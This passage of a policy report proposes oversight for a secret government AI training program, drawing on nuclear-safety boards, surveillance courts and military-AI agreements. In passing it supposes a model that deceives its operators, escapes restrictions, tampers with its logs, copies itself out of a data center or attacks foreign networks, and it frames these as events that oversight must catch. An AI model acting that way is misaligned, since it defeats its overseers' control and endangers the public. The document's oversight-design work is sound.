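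The memorandum relied on some real limits. The board advises rather than regulates, and the law excludes the safety of atomic weapons from its functions. But the memorandum left out the law's next sentence, which gives the board access to any weapons information it needs for its other work.

In July the Defense Nuclear Facilities Safety Board (2026) told Congress that its access problems were "the most significant in its history". The Department of Energy had explicitly refused eight requests in six months. It had also stopped cooperating with a review of electrical testers at Pantex, which matter because stray current in a nuclear explosive could be very dangerous. NNSA sent the board the slides from a regular safety call but no longer let the board's staff listen. Officials blacked out the parts of reports from the Nevada site that they considered outside the board's jurisdiction.

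Sosson (2026), one of the two officials who signed the memorandum, gave a presentation titled *Overview of the Defense Nuclear Facilities Safety Board* the day after the board's April letter. It stated that the department typically gives the board more than 3,000 documents a year. That may well be true, but an agency can provide thousands of documents and still withhold important ones.

An agency training a secret AI model could easily make the same arguments. It could call its experiment logs drafts, treat a cluster used for small experiments as a separate facility, or call the successor model a weapon. A law creating an AI board should therefore define the board's jurisdiction by the research, regardless of where the chips are, and let the board decide what it needs to see.

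### Two reports on surveillance

The Privacy and Civil Liberties Oversight Board began in 2004 as an office in the White House, and Congress made it an independent agency in 2007. Its five members serve six-year terms, and no more than three may belong to the same party. They can examine classified records at any executive agency, but the board has no staff stationed at the agencies, and agencies have no deadline for responding to its recommendations.

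The Privacy and Civil Liberties Oversight Board's most famous report, in January 2014, covered the NSA's bulk collection of Americans' phone records. A 3–2 majority concluded that the program was illegal. The majority rejected the secret court's broad reading of "relevant" because the records had no link to any particular investigation when the NSA collected them. The Patriot Act also named the FBI, not the NSA, as the agency that would receive the records.

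The board also found no case involving a threat to the United States in which the program had made a concrete difference to a counterterrorism investigation. The two dissenters, Rachel Brand and Elisebeth Collins Cook, thought that the government's reading of the law was reasonable and that the program might still prove useful.

The board's members briefed President Obama on their conclusions, and he then announced new limits on the program six days before they published their report. In March he proposed ending the bulk collection. A federal appeals court agreed with the board in 2015 that the law did not allow the collection, and Congress ended it that June. The board contributed to this outcome by giving the program's opponents an authoritative answer to the claim that the records were preventing attacks.

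The board was much less critical of Section 702 of FISA, under which the NSA collects foreigners' messages from American companies without a separate court order for each target. In July 2014 it found the core of the program lawful and valuable. It was concerned about the incidental collection of Americans' messages and later searches for them, but it recommended better rules and record keeping rather than an end to the program.

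By early 2016 the agencies had at least partly carried out, or were working on, all of the board's recommendations. In 2017 the NSA stopped collecting messages that merely mentioned a target, a practice the board had questioned, though the immediate cause was the agency's own violations of court rules. In 2023 the board's three Democrats went further and recommended requiring court approval for searches for Americans' messages. The House rejected a similar requirement in April 2024 by a vote of 212–212.

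A secret AI program would probably get the second kind of report, because no law currently forbids it and the agency could show that the resulting model was useful. The board could only recommend better procedures. If Congress passed a limit on AI research, the board could ask whether the agency was breaking the law, as it did with phone records.

Both 2014 reports also benefited from public attention. The board took up the phone program after Edward Snowden's leak in June 2013, about a week after the board's first full-time chairman started work. Its classified reviews seem to have had less effect. In early 2017 the board finished a "deep dive" into CIA activities, according to The Intercept's *The Government's Privacy Watchdog Is Basically Dead, Emails Reveal* (2017). The public did not learn that the board's CIA reviews had covered bulk collection until February 2022, after Senators Ron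 Wyden and Martin Heinrich pressed for their release. The released pages showed that CIA analysts still did not have to record why they were searching for information about Americans.

An AI board would work almost entirely in secret, so it could not count on neighbors, newspapers or voters to make an agency take its advice seriously. It would need other ways to apply pressure.

### Empty seats, clearances and dismissals

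Each board needs three members to do formal business. Travis LeBlanc, a former member of the privacy board, told Hendrix in *Watching the Watchers* that the privacy board cannot act as a board without a quorum. By a rough count, it has lacked one for about half the time since 2008. It had no members in its first years as an independent agency, when the Federation of American Scientists wrote that "for all practical purposes, there is no Board". It lost its quorum again in 2017 and 2021, so the problem predates the current administration.

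On January 21, 2025, a White House official emailed the three Democrats on the Privacy and Civil Liberties Oversight Board, asking them to resign within two days. LeBlanc and Edward Felten refused and were soon fired, according to JURIST's *US federal judge rules civil liberties oversight board members were improperly fired* (2025). They sued, and on May 21 Judge Reggie Walton ruled the dismissals unlawful and ordered both members reinstated. Three appeals judges suspended his order on July 1 in the D.C. Circuit's *LeBlanc v. United States Privacy and Civil Liberties Oversight Board* (2025).

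The law gives the members fixed terms but does not specify when a president may remove them. The Justice Department argued that they therefore had no clear protection, according to MLex's *US DOJ tells appeals court* (2025). Walton thought that Congress had implied protection by making the board independent. In October the appeals court paused the case until the Supreme Court decided a similar one, *Trump v. Slaughter*.

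That decision came on June 29, 2026. President Trump had fired Rebecca Slaughter, a member of the Federal Trade Commission, without giving one of the reasons the law required. The court ruled for Trump 6–3 and overturned a 1935 precedent. Under the ruling, Congress may not protect the heads of agencies "exercising executive power" from dismissal, as Sidley's *The End of the Independent Agency* (2026) explains. The court treated the Federal Reserve differently, deciding the same day that Trump could not fire Lisa Cook, a Fed governor, according to the National Constitution Center's *Supreme Court allows Trump to fire FTC member but not Fed director*.

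A board that only studies programs and gives advice can still argue that it does not exercise executive power. Walton's opinion described the privacy board's job as "analyzing and reporting". But the argument gets weaker with every power Congress adds. A board that could order an agency to stop a training run would almost certainly be exercising executive power, so Congress probably could not prevent the president from firing its members at will.

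The nuclear safety board lost its quorum without any dismissals. It had two members by early 2025, and one of them, acting chairman Thomas Summers, left when his term ended that October, according to Shetty's *U.S. Weapons Complex Safety Board at Risk* (2025). Patricia Lee has been the only member since. The 2020 act that strengthened the board's access had also stopped most members from staying after their terms ended. After a year without a quorum, the board lost the power to issue formal recommendations, as The Spokesman-Review had predicted. In November 2026 the White House had still not nominated enough people to restore the quorum, according to the Arms Control Association's *The Erosion of Independent Health and Safety Oversight* (2026).

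The resident inspectors have kept working because the board had delegated many routine tasks to its staff. They cannot issue a recommendation, but they still monitor the department.

The privacy board's remaining member, Beth Williams, served in Trump's first Justice Department. In 2026 the board issued a staff report supporting Section 702, under rules it adopted in October 2024 for periods without a quorum. Wyden accused Williams of telling Trump to do more warrantless spying, according to Nextgov's *Single-member surveillance watchdog backs 702 powers, raising independence questions* (2026). The report may be sound, but a full board's report would have included any dissent.

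A president can also sideline a member without dismissing them, by revoking their clearance. Under the privacy board's law, agencies need only help its members get clearances quickly, and the energy secretary can lawfully refuse access to anyone on the nuclear board's staff who lacks a clearance. Because of the *Egan* ruling, courts would seldom intervene.

### The government's own AI evaluators

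CAISI, the Commerce Department's testing center, is much less independent than Congress designed either board to be. It recently changed its name to the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence because President Trump prefers to call AI "super intelligence." Two former officials said the White House had asked the center's staff to report informally to a White House office, according to *Staff at the US center for AI safety* (2026), an Associated Press story carried by ABC News.

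The center has had little stable leadership. In April 2026 its new director lost the job within days of starting, and the next one resigned after a few months. The head of its parent institute now also runs the center. It has stopped publishing its evaluations, and in August members of Congress began asking why. Its annual budget is $10 million, about an eighth of its British counterpart's. At $3 per chip-hour, that budget would rent the machine in the reference case for about 33 hours.

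Supporters of the new arrangement say that a closer link to the president could bring the center more attention and money. That could help it test companies' models, since companies listen to the White House. But the link would be little help in reviewing a secret program that the president had approved. The center's independence will matter even more if Congress passes the SAFE AI Act.

In October 2026 Trump also created a task force, the Super Intelligence Force, and chose Jay Clayton, the director of national intelligence, to lead it. Its members include Emil Michael, the Pentagon's chief technology officer, and it reports to Trump and his chief of staff, according to Fortune's *Trump names national intelligence director Jay Clayton* (2026). Gold (2026), in *The national intelligence chief steering AI*, found that people in Washington had mostly praised Clayton's work so far. The task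 force has focused on using current law to make AI companies behave responsibly.

This group makes sense for coordinating policy because its members can get agencies to act, but it is badly placed to oversee government developers. Clayton oversees the intelligence agencies, and Michael is a senior official in the department that runs the program in the reference case, so neither could review such a program as an outsider.

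### A cleared AI review board

An AI board could have resident engineers, as the nuclear safety board does, and add protection against the ways both boards have failed. It might have five members serving staggered six-year terms, with at most three from one party. At least three should have led large training runs or tested frontier models. Most people with that experience have worked for companies that sell AI to the government, so members should have to sell their shares and stay out of decisions about former employers.

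The resident staff would do most of the board's work. Because AI agents run experiments through the night, each site would need an engineer on duty at all hours, which takes about five people. A board covering four data centers would need about 40 technical staff, including a central team of 20. Resident engineers would see the work as it happened, whereas the 1949 advisers who opposed the hydrogen bomb met for a weekend and relied on what officials told them.

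Board members would read the same protected copy of the logs as the inspector general, so the agency would not have to create another. They would also need to attend the meetings where staff decide what the agents may do next, because written records can omit part of the discussion, as the slides for NNSA's safety call did.

The board's engineers would arrive before any training run or agent-led research large enough to require notice to Congress. The board itself would carry out a full review when:

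- the agency first lets agents choose or judge experiments on a successor model;
- the agency adds to the list of decisions that agents may make alone;
- a model deceives its operators, escapes a restriction or tampers with its logs;
- a resident engineer reports that nobody at the agency can explain an important change to the training method.

The board would then send a recommendation to the head of the department, with copies to the cleared committee leaders. The nuclear board's 45-day deadline would last half of the reference run, so the reply should be due in five days. The machine would perform about 5.6 × 10^25 operations in those five days.

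When the board makes an urgent recommendation, the law could require the run to stop until the department's head replies in writing. The head could restart it within the hour by rejecting the advice and signing the reasons. The board would have very little power to command anyone, which should support the argument that it is advisory. This process would also put a senior official's name on every decision to ignore a serious warning. A board that had to approve each run in advance would more clearly exercise executive power.

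Congress could add pressure by requiring spending on a run to stop if the agency refused the board access or missed a deadline for replying, or if the president dismissed a member or canceled a member's clearance. In the last two cases, spending would resume after 30 days, once Congress had received the reasons. Anyone with access can verify these events, so the board would not be deciding the agency's budget. This matters because the Supreme Court held in *Bowsher v. Synar* (1986) that an official who decides which spending to cut is executing the law. A court might still object, but this design is safer than giving the board a general power to stop programs.

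When seats are empty, the rules should bar new training runs while the board has fewer than three members. The president would then have to fill the seats to continue the research, whereas today an agency gains freedom when its overseer has no quorum. If the remaining members could instead act for the whole board, a president could dismiss everyone except an ally.

The defense secretary could fairly object that a hostile Senate might stop an important program by refusing to confirm any board members. To prevent that, the law could let senior staff fill empty seats for up to seven months, in an order set in advance. It could also let members stay for a year after their terms end.

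The board should publish how many recommendations it made each year and how many the agencies rejected, without naming the programs. A foreign government would learn almost nothing useful from those two numbers. But if rejections rose suddenly, members of Congress who do not receive the secret reports would know to ask questions.

### Would more cleared people mean more leaks?

Agencies will object that each additional person who learns a secret might reveal it. This is true, but how much weight the objection deserves depends on how many people already know the secret.

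If each person with access independently has a 1 in 10,000 chance of leaking in a given year, the chance of at least one leak among n people that year is 1 − 0.9999^n. A program with 1,000 people would have a 9.5 percent chance, and adding 45 members and staff from an AI board would raise it to 9.9 percent. If only 30 people knew the secret, adding 45 would multiply the chance by two and a half, from 0.3 to about 0.75 percent.

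The true leak rate is unknown, but it has little effect on the comparison. A data center with 100,000 chips needs builders, technicians, security staff, engineers and contractors, so a secret program to train a frontier model would be closer to the large example. For a small research project, the law could limit access to one board member and two engineers.

The security risk depends on how much each person knows as well as on how many people have access. A board member who reviews every secret AI program could do more harm than a technician who knows one, and would be an obvious target for foreign spies. Resident engineers should therefore see only material from their own site, and only the five members should see material from several programs. The weights and detailed logs should stay at the data center, where members could read them but never take copies to the board's office.

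The history of leaks gives some reassurance that overseers with clearances can keep secrets. Fuchs and Snowden both worked inside the programs whose secrets they gave away, and Aldrich Ames and Robert Hanssen, two of the most damaging spies of the late Cold War, worked for the CIA and the FBI. On the oversight side, James Wolfe, a former security director for the Senate intelligence committee, pleaded guilty in 2018 to lying to the FBI about his contacts with reporters. But the nuclear safety board's staff have worked around weapons secrets for more than three decades without any publicly known leak on the scale of Fuchs's or Snowden's.

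A board might also prevent some leaks, because an engineer who can take a concern to an outsider with a clearance has less reason to call a journalist. There is little evidence on how often this happens. If the board had too many vacancies to act on a complaint, the engineer might still call a journalist.

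## Approval before the fact by courts and commissioners

The overseers described so far mostly review what an agency has done or advise it during the work. Under a rule of prior approval, the agency may not start until someone outside the program agrees. The United States, Britain and Canada already require this for much of their secret surveillance, and the approver is usually a serving or retired judge.

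### The timing problem

Most oversight deadlines suit programs that last for years. The Office of the Director of National Intelligence's *Annual Statistical Transparency Report* (2026) explains that a 2024 surveillance law tightened several of them. The Justice Department must now audit the FBI's searches for Americans' messages within 180 days, and the government has 180 days to review important surveillance rulings for release. The agency in the reference case could finish two 90-day training runs in that time. Earlier reviews took far longer. For example, the inspectors general reported on warrantless wiretapping almost eight years after it began.

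A late review is still useful if the agency can undo the harm. An agency that has collected messages illegally can delete them. It can also delete a dangerous model from its own machines, but that does not help if the model has already copied itself elsewhere. Even if it has not, deletion would be hard to demand by day 90, because the agency would have used about $650 million worth of computing and would have a new model that its commanders wanted.

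Prior approval also gives an agency a reason to answer questions promptly, because a slow answer holds up its own program. If inspectors instead ask for records during a run, an agency that answers slowly gains time to finish. However, a cautious or badly informed approver might delay work the country needs.

### How the surveillance court works

The Foreign Intelligence Surveillance Court, which Congress created in the 1978 surveillance law, has eleven federal district judges. The chief justice picks them, and they keep their ordinary judgeships for life, so the president cannot dismiss them.

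An application usually starts when an FBI or NSA officer swears to the facts. A senior security official certifies that the purpose is foreign intelligence, and the attorney general or a senior deputy approves the filing. Justice Department lawyers normally send the court a draft about a week before they want an order. A staff lawyer at the court studies it, asks questions and writes an analysis for the judge.

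To allow a wiretap, the judge must find probable cause that the target is a foreign power or its agent and uses the phone or account in question. The judge does not decide whether the surveillance is a good idea. The ODNI report notes that the court can also require special reports, hold hearings, and limit or end collection when an agency breaks the rules.

Nobody represents the target when the government applies to the Foreign Intelligence Surveillance Court for permission to conduct surveillance. In 2015 Congress partly addressed this by having the court designate outside advisers with security clearances, including experts in privacy law and technology. A judge must appoint one when a case raises a new or significant legal question, unless the judge finds that inappropriate. In 2024 the court and its appeals court made seven appointments, involving five people, according to the Administrative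 Office of the U.S. Courts. Congress extended the requirement that year to the yearly approval of Section 702 surveillance. Most ordinary applications still go ahead without an adviser.

### Whether the judges are a rubber stamp

From 1979 through 2012, the court approved almost 34,000 applications and refused 11. Critics concluded that the judges approve whatever the government sends them. The judges replied that most corrections happen before the government files a final application. In 2013 the presiding judge, Reggie Walton, told senators that the court's questions had led to substantive changes in 24 percent of matters over three months.

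The courts' administrative office has since published figures that include drafts. These are the results for wiretaps and physical searches, from the Administrative Office for 2024 and the Department of Justice for 2025:

| Result | 2024 | 2025 |
|---|---|---|
| Granted as proposed | 228 | 157 |
| Modified | 64 | 82 |
| Denied in part | 15 | 15 |
| Denied in full | 0 | 3 |
| Share modified or denied | 26% | 39% |

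The court can look passive in the Justice Department's count for 2025 because it includes only final applications, of which the judges modified just eight.

The larger figures support the judges' reply, but they include small modifications, such as a new reporting requirement or a shorter order. On the other hand, they leave out cases in which the government added facts to its application after a question from the court. A low refusal rate may mean that the judges are lenient or that agencies have learned what the judges will accept.

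Individual rulings are better evidence, and in some of them judges resisted the government. In January 2025 a judge refused to let the government use a surveillance technique because it did not meet the law's requirements, ODNI (2025) announced six months later. In March 2026 another judge renewed Section 702 for a year but objected to tools that analysts used to filter collected messages, according to The American Prospect. But in 2006 the court secretly approved the bulk collection of phone records. The judges seem fairly good at catching weak applications under settled law, but they did worse when the government proposed something new and nobody argued against it.

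### What the judges did not know

The phone records program also shows that a judge can impose a sensible condition and not learn that the agency is ignoring it. The court's 2006 orders let the NSA search the records only for numbers that it had reasonable grounds to connect to terrorism. The agency also compared each day's new records with an "alert list" and told the court that every number on the list met this standard. In January 2009 the government admitted that this was false; only 1,935 of the 17,835 numbers on the list met the standard.

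Judge Walton wrote in March 2009 that this safeguard had "never functioned effectively". He ordered the NSA to get the court's approval for each search, except in emergencies, but relaxed the order that September. The NSA explained that it had "no single person who had a complete technical understanding" of the system.

The false description lasted more than two and a half years. An outsider with access to the list could have exposed it in minutes, but the judges had no one to do this. About 89 percent of the numbers on the list did not meet the rule, so checking two at random would have had about a 99 percent chance of finding at least one violation.

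The 2011 case was more technical. Since 2008 the court had approved collection under Section 702 on the understanding that the NSA was collecting messages to, from or about particular foreign targets. In May 2011 the government told the court that the NSA's equipment on internet cables sometimes picked up bundles of messages, most of which might have nothing to do with a target. The NSA then reviewed a sample of about 50,000 items by hand, from which Judge John Bates estimated that the agency was collecting tens of thousands of purely domestic messages a year.

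Bates ruled in October that the NSA's rules for handling these bundles violated the Constitution. He gave the government 30 days to fix them or stop, and approved new rules in November. He also complained that this was the third time in less than three years that the government had disclosed a substantial misrepresentation about a major collection program. The public saw both judges' opinions only in 2013, after Snowden's leaks.

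These errors may have been honest, which makes them more worrying for AI. An agency's managers may tell a judge that engineers review every important decision by its AI agents, and believe it, when the engineers have started approving changes in batches to keep up. The agents may also rewrite the training method in the second week, so an application that was accurate on the first day no longer describes the run. If nobody at the NSA fully understood a system that people had built, an agency is even less likely to understand one that agents modify every night.

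The 2024 law requires applicants to certify that their applications are accurate and to include facts that weaken their case. These requirements were a response to the FBI's surveillance of Carter Page, a former Trump campaign adviser. The Justice Department's inspector general found 17 significant errors and omissions in the applications for that surveillance. Certification discourages concealment, but it would not have helped much in 2009, because the officials who described the alert list apparently misunderstood it themselves. A judge approving AI research would need an engineer to compare the application with the actual system.

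### British and Canadian approval

Britain's Investigatory Powers Act 2016 requires two approvals for the most intrusive surveillance, an arrangement called the "double lock". A minister first decides that a warrant is necessary and proportionate. A judicial commissioner, who must have been a senior judge, then reviews that decision, and the warrant takes effect only if the commissioner agrees. If the commissioner refuses, the minister may ask the head commissioner to reconsider, and the head commissioner's decision is final. The commissioners can consult a panel of technical experts, and their office inspects the agencies.

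The commissioners' annual reports show that they refuse well under 1 percent of warrants. As in the United States, this figure leaves out applications that the agencies corrected or dropped after questions, so it does not prove that the commissioners are lenient. A clearer weakness emerged in 2019, when MI5, the domestic security service, disclosed that it had been mishandling data collected under warrants. The commissioners had kept approving warrants because they did not know about the problem. A tribunal ruled in 2023 that MI5 had held some of this data unlawfully since late 2014.

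British intelligence agencies need authorization to keep large datasets about people. In 2024, Parliament created a lighter procedure for data with little expectation of privacy, partly so that the agencies could use it to train AI. A commissioner can therefore have a say over the data used to train a model, but no commissioner has to approve the training run.

Canada's Intelligence Commissioner, a retired judge, has reviewed ministers' authorizations since 2019. The commissioner checks whether the minister's conclusions are reasonable, normally within 30 days, and an authorization takes effect only if the commissioner approves it. Canada's signals intelligence agency, the Communications Security Establishment, needs only a handful of these authorizations a year. Each covers a broad program, so the work is more like reviewing a few large training runs than approving hundreds of wiretaps.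 The commissioner has approved some authorizations only in part, and publishes redacted decisions.

However, the agency's cyber operations against foreign targets need approval only from ministers, not from the commissioner. If Canada adopted the same exception for AI research, an agency could avoid needing the commissioner's approval by describing its model as a tool for cyber operations.

### Government review of company models

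The US government has begun reviewing some AI models before release, but the arrangement covers models that companies build. President Trump's order of June 2, published in the Federal Register as *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (2026), told agencies to develop classified tests of models' ability to carry out cyberattacks. The NSA's director decides which models count as "covered frontier models". Developers may then give the government access for up to 30 days before they release a covered model to selected partners. A May draft allowed 90 days, according to TechTarget.

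The administration finished the detailed framework by August 1 but did not release it, though OpenAI, Google and Anthropic had seen a draft. Constantin (2026) pointed out in *The White House says its AI framework is done* that the framework itself is not classified, although the tests and thresholds are. The legal group Protect Democracy sued on September 1 for the text, the names of the participating companies and the legal basis (*Uncovering the Trump administration's secret rules for AI model release*, 2026). The two sides reached an agreement that month, but the administration later declined to hand over key documents, according to The Information's *Trump Administration Refuses to Release Information on AI Testing Framework*.

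Although the order does not authorize mandatory licensing, the Center for American Progress' *The Trump Administration Has Created a De Facto Licensing System* (2026) argues that the review is voluntary in name only. On June 12 the Commerce Department used export controls to force Anthropic's Mythos and Fable models off the market. Two weeks later OpenAI limited the launch of GPT-5.6 to a small group of partners at the government's request, and the administration cleared a broad launch in July. OpenAI had seen what happened to a competitor, so its limited launch is strong evidence of pressure. But the Congressional Research Service's *Controlling Advanced Artificial Intelligence* (2026) warned that the order leaves gaps if major developers decline to take part or if the 30 days are too short to find the risks.

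No public rule applies a comparable check to models that the government trains. The June order would be a poor basis for one because its review takes place between training and release, and the agency in the reference case never releases its model. The review also assesses hacking ability, not how much of the research AI agents did. NSPM-11 requires national security AI systems to be controllable, but its public text does not require anyone outside the agency to confirm that they are.

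The NSA's role would be a further problem. The Federation of American Scientists' *Towards Evidence-Based Frontier AI Safety* (2026) objects that the agency's director both sets the standard and decides which models meet it. It recommends using federally funded research centers, such as MIT Lincoln Laboratory, as outside assessors. These centers have secure buildings and technical staff and don't rely on AI companies for money, but they depend on the Defense Department, so they would be much less independent when assessing one of its models.

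An older American precedent for advance approval of the government's own risky research is PD/NSC-25, a 1977 directive from President Carter. It set up White House review, with some decisions reserved for the president, before agencies conducted experiments that might do large-scale damage to the environment. The directive rested on the principle that an agency should not be the only judge of whether its experiment is safe. But White House review is a weak check on a secret program that the president wants.

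### A procedure for approving training runs

Congress would first have to decide who would approve the research. After the Supreme Court's ruling in *Trump v. Slaughter*, the president could probably dismiss an American version of Canada's commissioner at will. The president could not dismiss a federal judge, but the Constitution limits federal courts to deciding "cases" and "controversies". Lower courts have upheld the surveillance court partly because issuing warrants is a traditional task for judges, which approving research is not.

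A procedure modeled on Britain's double lock could be a partial answer. The head of the department would sign a decision that the run complied with the research limit. A judge of the surveillance court would then review whether the decision was lawful and supported by the evidence, as judges ordinarily do with officials' decisions. A lawyer with a security clearance would argue against the decision in every case. If the Supreme Court still struck down the judge's role, the law could instead require Congress to approve each run by resolution.

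The court could manage the workload. It handled 257 applications for wiretaps and searches in 2025, and very few agencies could afford a run of 10^27 operations, so a judge could spend several days on each proposed run.

The agency would apply for approval 30 days before the run, when its notice to Congress was also due. The application would include that notice, the code that controls what the agents may do, and the results of safety tests on the current model, including failed tests. The department head would certify that the application was accurate and disclose any staff objections.

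An engineer from the proposed AI review board would serve as technical adviser and have two weeks to check the application against the real system. The adviser would read a random sample of the agents' logs, watch the agents run small experiments and interview the staff who supervise them. The adviser would then send a report to the judge and both lawyers.

The judge would decide whether people would really make the decisions that the law reserves for them, whether complete logs would exist outside the agency's control, and whether the run would stop if the model failed a specified test. The judge would not decide whether the model was worth building. The first question does not require an understanding of machine learning. For example, a judge can see that an engineer who approves 400 changes in four hours has 36 seconds for each. If the judge had not ruled after 30 days, the run could not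 start, but the agency could appeal to the three-judge court that hears appeals from the surveillance court.

An approval would cover one run, up to a fixed number of operations. A wiretap order against an American can last 90 days, but an AI order of that length would cover the whole reference run. The approval should therefore end early if the agency changed the list of decisions agents may make, or if it changed the training method beyond what its application described. The agency would then need an amended order. It could prepare by asking in advance for permission to choose among several methods.

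**Checks during the run.** The agency would send the judge and the adviser the same reports that Congress receives about every 27 days. The approval would lapse if the agency failed to send one. Unless the model had failed a test, the run could continue while the adviser read a report, because idling 100,000 chips would waste about $7.2 million a day at $3 per chip-hour. A pause would lose little work, because engineers regularly save copies of a model during training.

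If the application turned out to be false, the judge could order the agency to stop the run and lock away the unfinished model. British commissioners can similarly order the destruction of material collected under an urgent warrant that they later refuse to approve.

**Emergency start.** All three countries let officials begin urgent surveillance without approval. The table shows how much computing the machine in the reference case could do under the same rules:

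| Country | Emergency rule | Operations by the deadline |
|---|---|---|
| United States | Attorney general may start, but must apply to the court within seven days | 7.8 × 10^25 |
| Britain | Minister may start; a commissioner must decide by the end of the third working day after issue | About 4.4 × 10^25, or more over a weekend |
| Canada | Minister may authorize up to five days without the commissioner | 5.6 × 10^25 |

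For AI, the head of the department could start a run in an emergency and apply to the judge within 48 hours, the deadline for notifying Congress. The run would have to pause at 10^26 operations unless the judge had approved it. An emergency start would delay the review but leave the research limit in place, so people would still have to choose the experiments. Lifting that limit would require the separate exemption from Congress.

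None of this would work if an agency did not apply for approval, as happened with the NSA's wiretapping in 2001. Surveillance law offers some protection against that because a court order shields phone companies from lawsuits, so they normally want one before they help. A research limit could similarly require the contractors who run a data center to check for a valid approval before starting a large job, and penalize them if they did not. In 2001, however, phone companies accepted letters from the executive branch instead of court orders, and Congress later gave them immunity. The AI law should therefore state that only the judge's order, or a signed emergency start that has not expired, protects a contractor.

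## International agreements on military AI

Judges, boards and committees can bind only their own country's agencies, and officials who oppose limits on secret AI programs often argue that rivals would continue without such limits. An international agreement could address that objection by binding rivals too. Governments have produced several texts on military AI since 2023. Most cover how armed forces use it, and a few cover decisions to launch nuclear weapons. None of them limits AI research, so the agency in the reference case could train its successor model without violating any of them.

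### Rules on using military AI

The State Department launched the *Political Declaration on Responsible Military Use of Artificial Intelligence and Autonomy* in February 2023 and released a final text that November. By then 47 states had endorsed it, according to Vergun's *U.S. Endorses Responsible AI Measures for Global Militaries*. China and Russia were not among the early endorsers listed in DailyAI's *31 Countries endorse US guardrails for military use of AI*.

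The declaration comes closer to the reference case than any other text because it covers the development of military AI as well as its use. It calls for senior officials to oversee the development of systems with serious consequences. It also calls for military AI to have "explicit, well-defined uses", and for its design and documentation to be "transparent to and auditable by their relevant defense personnel". Under the declaration, states should check that the safety features of systems that keep learning have not degraded.

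An agency that took these measures seriously would struggle to justify the reference run, because a general-purpose model has no well-defined use and auditors would have trouble following experiments that no person had reviewed. But an agency could still define the use as "AI research" and have its own staff do the audit. The measures are also voluntary. Endorsing states promise to "release appropriate information" about how they carry out the measures, and each state decides what is appropriate.

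A series of summits on responsible military AI began in The Hague in the same month. More than 60 governments, including the United States and China, signed the first summit's call to action, which was not legally binding, according to the South China Morning Post's *US, China, other nations urge ‘responsible’ use of military artificial intelligence*. About 60 endorsed a more detailed "Blueprint for Action" in Seoul in September 2024, but China did not. At the third summit, in A Coruña, Spain, in February 2026, only 35 of the 85 countries present endorsed the final declaration, and neither the United States nor China was among them. The American refusal came after a change of administration, so it may reflect US politics more than the content of the text.

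Of these efforts, only the United Nations talks on autonomous weapons could produce a treaty. They take place under the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons, which has 128 parties and decides by consensus, so one country can block an agreement. Before the convention's review conference in November 2026, Austria, Brazil, Mexico and four other countries proposed negotiating a binding protocol. The campaign group Stop Killer Robots counted 98 states that supported a binding instrument or were open to negotiating one, according to Jurist's *UN arms conference falls short of treaty mandate on autonomous weapons* (2026).

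The proposal was weakened during the last night of negotiations. Løvold (2026), in *Russia and the United States block legal rules on AI weapons*, followed the drafts for Lex International, a group that supports a treaty. At about 2 a.m. on Saturday, the text still called for states to negotiate an instrument with "prohibitions and restrictions", but no longer required it to be binding. Russia reportedly objected to both "negotiate" and "prohibitions and restrictions". By 3:30, the prohibitions had been removed and "negotiate" had been changed to "elaborate". An expert group will work on the text in 2027 and 2028, and the parties will then decide whether it will be binding.

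The United States had favored voluntary norms, while Russia argued that the existing law of war was enough. The UN's disarmament chief, Izumi Nakamitsu, nevertheless called the result a "significant achievement" (ABC News, *Nations at UN talks on AI killer robots agree to more talks*, 2026).

Even the protocol that the seven countries wanted would have covered only weapons that select and attack targets without human intervention, so it would not have applied to a model in a data center that designs other models. But the talks suggest that consensus among 128 states is a poor way to negotiate a research limit. Very few countries can afford a run of 10^27 operations, so those few could start with an agreement among themselves.

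### Human control of nuclear weapons

In November 2024, Presidents Biden and Xi met in Lima and affirmed that humans should keep control over the decision to use nuclear weapons. Both governments put this in their written accounts of the meeting. The United States, Britain and France had made a similar pledge in 2022. The first version of the Political Declaration also contained one, but the State Department left it out of the final text.

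The Lima statement covers only the decision to use nuclear weapons. AI can still interpret a missile warning or recommend a response, as long as a person gives the order. The statement sets up no inspections and creates no legal duty.

The two leaders could easily agree not to let a machine launch nuclear weapons because neither gave up much. A country that allowed it would put itself in enormous danger and gain little, since a leader can already order a launch within minutes. A limit on automated AI research would be harder to agree on because the possible military gain is larger and governments disagree about the danger.

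### The US-Chinese talks of 2026

The Trump administration and China held their first AI dialogue during trade talks in September 2026, according to Global Times' *China, US hold first dialogue on AI* (2026). Xi then made a state visit to Washington. The Business Times' *‘Under human control’* (2026) reported that Xi urged that AI stay under human control, while Trump resisted curbs.

Both governments published written results on September 26. The Chinese text, Xinhua's *China and the United States reach eight deliverables and understandings* (2026), contains two commitments on AI: a regular dialogue to "exchange views on risks and benefits related to AI", with the next meeting in November, and a channel for communicating about AI incidents. *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions* (Berkowitz, 2026) reports that the White House called the talks the "Super Intelligence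 Dialogue". According to ABC News' *China and the US agree to set up a new AI safety* (2026), the two militaries also agreed to finish a memorandum on crisis communication.

Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent wanted a channel that the United States and China could use to alert each other quickly if one of their own models caused a serious incident. The channel could be useful if a model escaped from a data center and started attacking foreign networks. But the public statements did not say who would staff it or what would happen after a warning, according to EconoTimes' *U.S.-China AI Talks Are Due in November, but Alert Thresholds Remain Unclear* (2026).

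Sending such a warning could reveal that a secret program exists. The agency in the reference case would probably want to wait until it was sure the model had left the building, and by then it might be too late. Each government could authorize an official outside the agency, in advance, to send a warning without the agency's consent.

The November agreement is known mainly from officials' statements. Trump and Xi met in Shenzhen on November 19. The next day, Bessent told CNBC they had agreed that humans should be involved in "any military decisions that SI makes" (SI is the administration's abbreviation for super intelligence). He added that "the SI should not be allowed to be autonomous for major military actions", according to AsiaOne's *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* (2026). The first rule is broader, because it also covers the thousands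 of small decisions an army makes that aren't major military actions.

Neither side has explained how the understanding would work, as Udinmwen noted in *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI* (2026). A remark in a television interview does not bind either government.

| Text or talks | What it covers | Form | United States | China |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Political Declaration, 2023 | Developing and using military AI | Voluntary | Endorsed | Did not endorse |
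| The Hague summit, 2023 | Using military AI | Voluntary | Signed | Signed |
| Seoul summit, 2024 | Using military AI | Voluntary | Endorsed | Did not endorse |
| Lima statement, 2024 | Deciding to use nuclear weapons | Separate written accounts | Joined | Joined |
| A Coruña summit, 2026 | Using military AI | Voluntary | Did not endorse | Did not endorse |
| Washington summit, September 2026 | Dialogue and incident warnings | Separate written accounts | Joined | Joined |
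| Shenzhen talks, November 2026 | Military decisions that involve AI | Bessent's spoken account | Affirmed | Agreed, according to Bessent |
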